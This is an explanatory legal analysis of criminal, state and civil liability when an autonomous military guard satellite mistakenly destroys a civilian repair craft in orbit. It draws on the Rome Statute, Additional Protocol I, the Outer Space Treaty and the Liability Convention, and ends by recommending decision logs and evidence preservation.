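The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), limits the court to trying natural persons, so the guard itself cannot be prosecuted there. The statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. The accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means they lacked either. An operator who believed the repair craft was an enemy weapon therefore did not commit this crime, however careless the mistake.

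It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. This crime fits the interceptor better, because an operator can know about the fragments without knowing who owns the target. But Lee, in *Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability* (2024), calls the proportionality test extremely subjective. One of his examples is the Old Bridge at Mostar, which soldiers and civilians both used. In 2013 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Bosnian Croat leaders of destroying it, but the appeal judges overturned that finding in 2017 because the bridge had been a military target. Somebody who destroyed a shared satellite could try a similar defence.

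Additional Protocol I has its own list of grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute. These must be "wilful", and in the case of General Stanislav Galić the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted that word to include recklessness. On that reading, an operator who saw a serious risk that the craft was civilian and fired anyway could be guilty. However, an unlawful attack is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. The repair craft had no crew, so its loss would qualify only if somebody on Earth died or was seriously injured as a result.

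The ICC would also need jurisdiction. It can try nationals of its member states, and anyone accused of a crime on a member's territory, ship or aircraft. Orbit is not part of any state's territory, and a spacecraft is neither a ship nor an aircraft, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the operator's nationality or the location of the ground station. The United States, Russia, China and India are not members.

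### When a commander answers

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Lee thinks this doctrine does not work for autonomous weapons, partly because he says it requires the commander and the subordinate to share the intent to commit the crime. That is hard to reconcile with the standard he quotes, since a commander who merely should have known about a crime did not share the intent to commit it. His stronger objection is that a machine cannot form the intent that a war crime requires, so the guard's mistake is not a crime that the commander failed to prevent. Lee adds that nobody can punish a robot, but this matters less because a commander who learns of a fault can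 switch the guard off.

Command responsibility still applies when both the commander and the subordinate are people. If the duty officer recognised the repair craft and deliberately let the guard fire, the officer may have committed a war crime. A commander who had seen that officer do the same thing before and had done nothing could also be held responsible.

### Which person answers for each cause

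The operator who approved the strike within seconds would most likely be disciplined for neglecting a duty, which many armed forces punish even without a war crime. A commander who allowed ten seconds for each alarm arguably deserves more blame, because no operator could have done the job properly in that time. The planning officer who loaded the wrong profile is in much the same position as the operator, because the duty to take precautions also covers those who plan an attack.

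The duty officer who read the company's message has the weakest defence. If the officer understood that the approaching craft was the one in the message, they knew it was civilian and could have stopped the attack. If the officer forgot the message, the failure looks more like negligence.

The engineers who hid the sensor fault could face prosecution for fraud, but a war crimes case against them would be weak. The Rome Statute punishes people who assist a crime only if their purpose was to facilitate it, and these engineers wanted to sell a satellite. The operator and commander acted reasonably on the information they had.

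If the behaviour was unforeseeable, probably nobody committed a crime. An investigator would then examine the earlier decision to give this software control of an interceptor in a part of the ring that civilian craft use.

### The accountability gap and the case against it

A concealed fault or unforeseeable behaviour can create what lawyers call an accountability gap, where there may be nobody to punish. The operator can reasonably argue that the device had a good record. The developer can reasonably argue that it never chose the target, time or place, and that it finished its work before the war began.

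Civil courts may not help. Lee explains that foreign states usually enjoy immunity from lawsuits and that American law bars claims over the combatant activities of US forces. In 1992, an American appeals court rejected claims by relatives of the people on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, both against the United States and against companies that had built the ship's combat system.

People who deny that autonomous weapons create a special gap in responsibility can point to wrongful strikes caused by human error for which no one was found criminally responsible. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because officials had the wrong address for the intended target, a Yugoslav military supply agency. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor did not hold the aircrew responsible, because other people had given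 them the wrong target. It also thought criminal charges against senior leaders were inappropriate, because another agency had misinformed them. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation.

Another reply is that the wrongful act is the commander's decision to switch on a weapon without good grounds to trust it. A court then doesn't need to explain why the software later chose a particular spacecraft. The 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons take a similar approach.

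These replies are convincing for four of the five causes, if discipline, fraud charges and compensation count as accountability. They are weaker for the fifth, unforeseeable behaviour. After the Belgrade bombing, investigators could identify people who had used a bad method to locate a building. With a large neural network, investigators might find that everyone followed a sound procedure and the network failed anyway.

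### What the state owes under the law of war

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state at war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Massingham and Stephens trace the same rule to a 1907 Hague convention and cite supporting military manuals from a dozen countries, including Russia and the United States.

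They find it unclear how the rule would apply to autonomous weapons. Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar they discuss, writes of a weapon that ends up violating protected rights, which seems to make the weapon the violator. It is simpler to hold the state responsible for the soldier's act of activating the weapon. The state then cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the guard satellite is not a member of its armed forces.

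Article 91 still requires a violation. The careless approval, the wrong profile and the ignored warning would all breach the duty to take precautions. But if the soldiers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, they probably broke no rule of humanitarian law, and the repair company might get nothing under Article 91. States sometimes pay anyway, as in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, without accepting legal liability.

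### When a private company runs the satellite

Suppose a company operates the guard under contract. In general international law, a state answers for a private group's conduct mainly if it instructed the group or had "effective control" over that conduct. The International Court of Justice applied this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the court did not attribute their violations to it because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had directed those particular acts.

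Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is much stricter. It makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi 2008) describes the rule as a compromise between the United States, which wanted companies to be free to use space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity there.

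On the prevailing reading, Article VI makes a state responsible for everything its companies do in space. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, under which the state answers only for failing to authorise and supervise them properly. If the company running the guard had hidden a fault from a careful regulator, the state would be responsible on the prevailing reading but might not be on Pedrazzi's. The disagreement affects more and more activity, since commercial providers accounted for 70 per cent of launches by late 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025).

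### Whether a malfunction could draw a state into war

Massingham and Stephens worry about how Article VI interacts with the rules on the use of force. If the law treats what a company's malfunctioning satellite does as an act of its state, destroying the neutral repair craft could count as one state using force against another. The guard's state might then have violated the UN Charter and begun an armed conflict with the neutral state, although no person decided to attack it.

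They answer that a mistaken strike would not start an armed conflict. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention excludes situations that result from a mistake, or from individuals exceeding their authority, from the law of armed conflict, though the state may still be internationally responsible for them. On this view, the guard's state would owe the neutral state reparation but would not be at war with it.

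Massingham and Stephens acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what counts as a mistake here. They doubt whether a state can argue mistake if it built no fail-safe or never considered that its system might damage others. No state practice settles the point. The argument is stronger when the fault was hidden than when the state ignored a warning, and a state would find it hard to use the argument twice for the same defect.

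Stephens and Jarose, writing for the Lieber Institute, report that the editors of the *Woomera Manual* refused to extend Article VI's broad attribution to questions of force and armed attack. Stephens was one of those editors, so the report is not independent support. The editors' position helps the state only if a company operates the guard. If the state's own armed forces operate it, their acts are the state's acts under ordinary international law, and the state has to rely on the argument from mistake.

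The result also depends on whether a war is already under way. Mačák explains in *Silent War* (2018) that the law of armed conflict applies only if there is an armed conflict, so a hostile act in peacetime raises the question of whether it starts one. If the guard destroyed the repair craft in peacetime and everyone accepted that it was a mistake, the law of armed conflict would not apply, and there could be no war crime. The victims would have to rely on space law and the general law of state responsibility.

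To reduce these risks, Massingham and Stephens recommend that states tighten domestic laws on autonomous devices in space and that armed forces agree on safe zones and on how to interpret one another's intentions. More boldly, they suggest some form of collective or "team" responsibility, alongside that of states and individuals. This could cover an engineer, planner and operator who each contributed a little to the failure. However, they only sketch the idea, and it might be unfair to a team member who had warned the others.

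### Who pays under the Liability Convention

The 1972 Liability Convention (*Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*) deals with compensation rather than punishment. It makes the launching state liable, meaning any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the guard satellite was launched from another country's spaceport, both countries are launching states and a victim can claim the full amount from either.

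A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. If part of the guard fell on a house, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness. The launching state could reduce its liability only by proving gross negligence or intent to cause damage on the claimant's side, and it could not do so if its activity had violated international law.

In space, a state is liable for damage to another state's space object only if the damage is due to its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The repair craft's government and the owner of the weather satellite that the fragment hit would therefore both have to prove fault. On a literal reading of Article IV, the weather satellite's owner could claim from both the repair craft's state and the guard's state even if only one was at fault. The two states would then divide the compensation according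 to their share of the fault, so a state that was not at fault should recover what it paid.

The Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. Pedrazzi considers it an open question whether this covers damage by radio waves. If the guard had only jammed the repair craft and the refuelling had failed, the company might have no claim.

The procedure for claiming compensation is weak. Only states can claim, and they have one year from the damage or from identifying the launching state. If negotiations haven't settled the claim after a year, either side can demand a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Only Canada has ever made a claim, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive fragments over its territory in 1978. It asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed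 to pay about half without admitting liability.

### What fault means when software chose

The Convention does not define fault, and Pedrazzi points out that space activities have no clear standards of diligence. Autonomous software gives states a new way to deny fault. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, warns that a state could claim it breached no standard of care because the AI acted by itself. *AI in orbit*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds that an operator could argue that behaviour nobody had programmed was unforeseeable. Long (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, suggests that AI could negate the fault requirement altogether.

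The excuse fails because a state can foresee the risk of error even if nobody could foresee that the guard would misjudge this craft in this light. A state that tested the guard properly has an estimate of how often it misjudges harmless craft. With the invented figures in the earlier calculation, arrangement C would make about two wrong engagements a year. A government that accepted that estimate foresaw wrong strikes. Failing to make an estimate would be careless in a different way.

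This makes fault depend on the choices people made before the strike. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), by the group that wanted an operator always in the loop, similarly suggests that fault may lie in how people programmed, tested or deployed a system. It is still unclear how low the error rate must be for a state to have taken enough care. Li therefore proposes standards of care written for AI systems. A rule requiring the operating state to prove it had taken enough care would help victims even more, because that state holds most of the evidence.

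The guard's state may reply that the repair company was also at fault for manoeuvring near a military satellite without notice. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires consultation before activities that may interfere harmfully with others. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that automated manoeuvres happen too fast for consultation. The guard's state may also have to explain whether it consulted its neighbours before stationing an armed satellite among them, since it had months to do so.

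| Cause | Who is most likely to answer | Did the state violate humanitarian law? | Was the state at fault under the Liability Convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless choice of target | Operator, perhaps also the commander | Yes | Yes |
| Concealed sensor fault | Engineers, for fraud | Doubtful, unless its own tests should have found the fault | Depends on its testing and on whether it answers for the manufacturer |
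| Wrong profile | Planning officer | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored warning | Duty officer, possibly for a war crime | Yes | Yes |
| Unforeseeable behaviour | Perhaps nobody | Doubtful | Disputed, but likely if it knew the error rate was high |

### Whether the Convention applies between enemies

The repair craft's state is at peace with the guard's state, so there is little reason to set the Convention aside. It is less clear whether an enemy could claim for its own satellites. Kilibarda (2015), in *The Militarization of Outer Space and the Liability Convention*, argues that it could, because the Convention contains no exception for war. He also thinks it would be absurd if states had to pay for accidents but not for deliberate attacks. He allows that a state acting in self-defence against an illegal attack might escape liability.

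Under the Liability Convention, a state without diplomatic relations with the launching state can present its claim through another country or the UN Secretary-General, so the procedure could work during a war. The UN's International Law Commission also concluded in 2011 that armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend treaties.

But Kilibarda's reading could make a state pay for destroying an enemy military satellite that humanitarian law allowed it to attack, although it would owe nothing for lawfully sinking an enemy warship. A more specialised body of law usually takes priority over a general one. That rule does not settle the matter, because the *Woomera Manual* treats humanitarian law and space law as equally specialised, according to ISMLLW-BE (2024), the Belgian group of an international society for military law. The most sensible solution is probably to hold that a lawful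 attack on an enemy is not "fault". Neutral victims would still be protected, as would enemies whose satellites were attacked unlawfully.

Kilibarda also notes the odd result that a state could be liable for destroying a satellite with another space object but not with a weapon based on Earth. The guard's interceptor clearly counts as a space object, since it went into orbit as part of a satellite.

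### Whether the developer's state is responsible

Suppose the manufacturer that hid the sensor defect is foreign. The guard's state can argue that neither it nor anyone it is responsible for was at fault. The manufacturer's state did not launch the guard, so the Liability Convention does not apply to it. The repair company might then receive nothing, even though everyone agrees that somebody hid the defect.

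The space-law institute's working group split over whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty could help decide who is responsible. One member argued that the software developer's state could be, because it is probably the only state able to supervise the developer's updates and maintenance. Others held that responsibility belongs to the state that deploys and controls the spacecraft. The group left the question open, illustrating the difficulty with a satellite that one country operates using software from a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth.

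In McGill's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Stefan-Michael Wedenig makes the fullest case for holding the developer's state responsible. He argues that an activity on Earth is a space activity if people direct it primarily and intentionally toward space, and that writing specialised software for satellites meets this test. The drafters of Article VI also intended it to apply broadly. The main objection, from the working group's report, is that software is a component like a solar panel or a camera, and nobody thinks that making a camera is a space activity.

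Wedenig's argument is plausible for targeting software that engineers wrote for the guard, but much weaker for a general-purpose model that somebody later adapted. The argument also doesn't force a choice between the two states, since Pedrazzi accepts that several states can be responsible for one private activity. Still, the operating state is the better one for the victim to pursue, because it chose the supplier, had a duty to test the weapon, and can write a contract that lets it recover the money from the manufacturer.

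### Lee's proposal to copy the Outer Space Treaty

Lee wants to close the accountability gap with a new treaty on autonomous weapons, modelled on the Outer Space Treaty. It would start with agreed definitions and limit weapons as Article IV does. It would make states responsible for private developers, as Article VI does for private space companies. It would also include a liability clause like Article VII, which makes launching states liable for the damage their space objects cause. Lee doesn't present the treaty as a perfect solution, but he prefers it to a complete ban on development, which he considers unrealistic.

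The guard satellite is a useful test of the idea because the treaty Lee wants to copy already binds most spacefaring states. Article VI prevents a state from denying responsibility for a private operator. Article VII is less helpful. It does not mention fault, but the Liability Convention, which states wrote to fill in the details, requires fault for damage in space. Lee expects a similar clause to let victims sue the military, whereas the Convention leaves claims to governments. His treaty also would not make it easier to convict anyone, although much of his account of the gap concerns criminal law.

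A new treaty would do more if it made states absolutely liable when their autonomous weapons hit civilian objects by mistake, as they already are when their space objects cause damage on Earth. Nobody would then have to prove what a neural network's designers could have foreseen. The states that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably resist this one too.

### Records that would let an investigator find the cause

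The guard's state would hold most of the evidence about the strike. The space-law institute's working group recommends decision logs and clear chains of command for autonomous systems in space. For the guard, four kinds of record would let an investigator tell the five causes apart.

The authorisation should name the person who gave it and state the permitted targets, weapons, period and zone. It should also record the facts that person relied on, such as the expected civilian traffic and the estimated error rate. If that rate was high, the state cannot easily claim that a wrong strike was unforeseeable.

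The profile version matters because a planner may load a profile other than the one the reviewers approved. The guard can calculate a digital fingerprint of its profile and software, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and transmit it at every activation. If the code differs from the approved one, somebody changed the file. If the codes match and the braking condition is missing, the reviewers also missed the mistake.

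The sensor data should include the raw pictures and measurements as well as the guard's conclusions. Engineers can compare the guard's distance readings with tracking from the ground, which would expose the glare fault. They can also rerun the recorded data through the same software. A different result would make a hardware fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, more likely. Investigators would also need the manufacturer's internal test files to prove that it concealed the glare problem, so the purchase contract should give them access.

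If the guard's camera takes one 15-megabyte picture a second, it will produce about 75 gigabytes in the 83 minutes a slow craft takes to cover 50 kilometres. Sending the pictures over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take nearly 17 hours. The guard should therefore transmit the track and its classification at once, then protect the pictures from deletion until they have reached the ground.

The log should timestamp the operator's actions with the same clock as the sensor data. It should include what was on the screen, which commands the operator sent, and every call or message that reached the control room. These records would show whether the operator took three seconds or three minutes to approve the strike, and whether the duty officer opened the repair company's message before the guard fired.

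The state should keep a copy of the files outside the unit that operates the guard, because that unit has the strongest motive to alter them. One year is too short to keep the copy, because under the Liability Convention a claimant has a year to file, negotiations can last another year, and a commission then has a further year to decide, not counting the months it may take to appoint its members. The state will be tempted to withhold the files to protect military secrets, but refusing carries a risk. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the other side controlled the place where the proof was.
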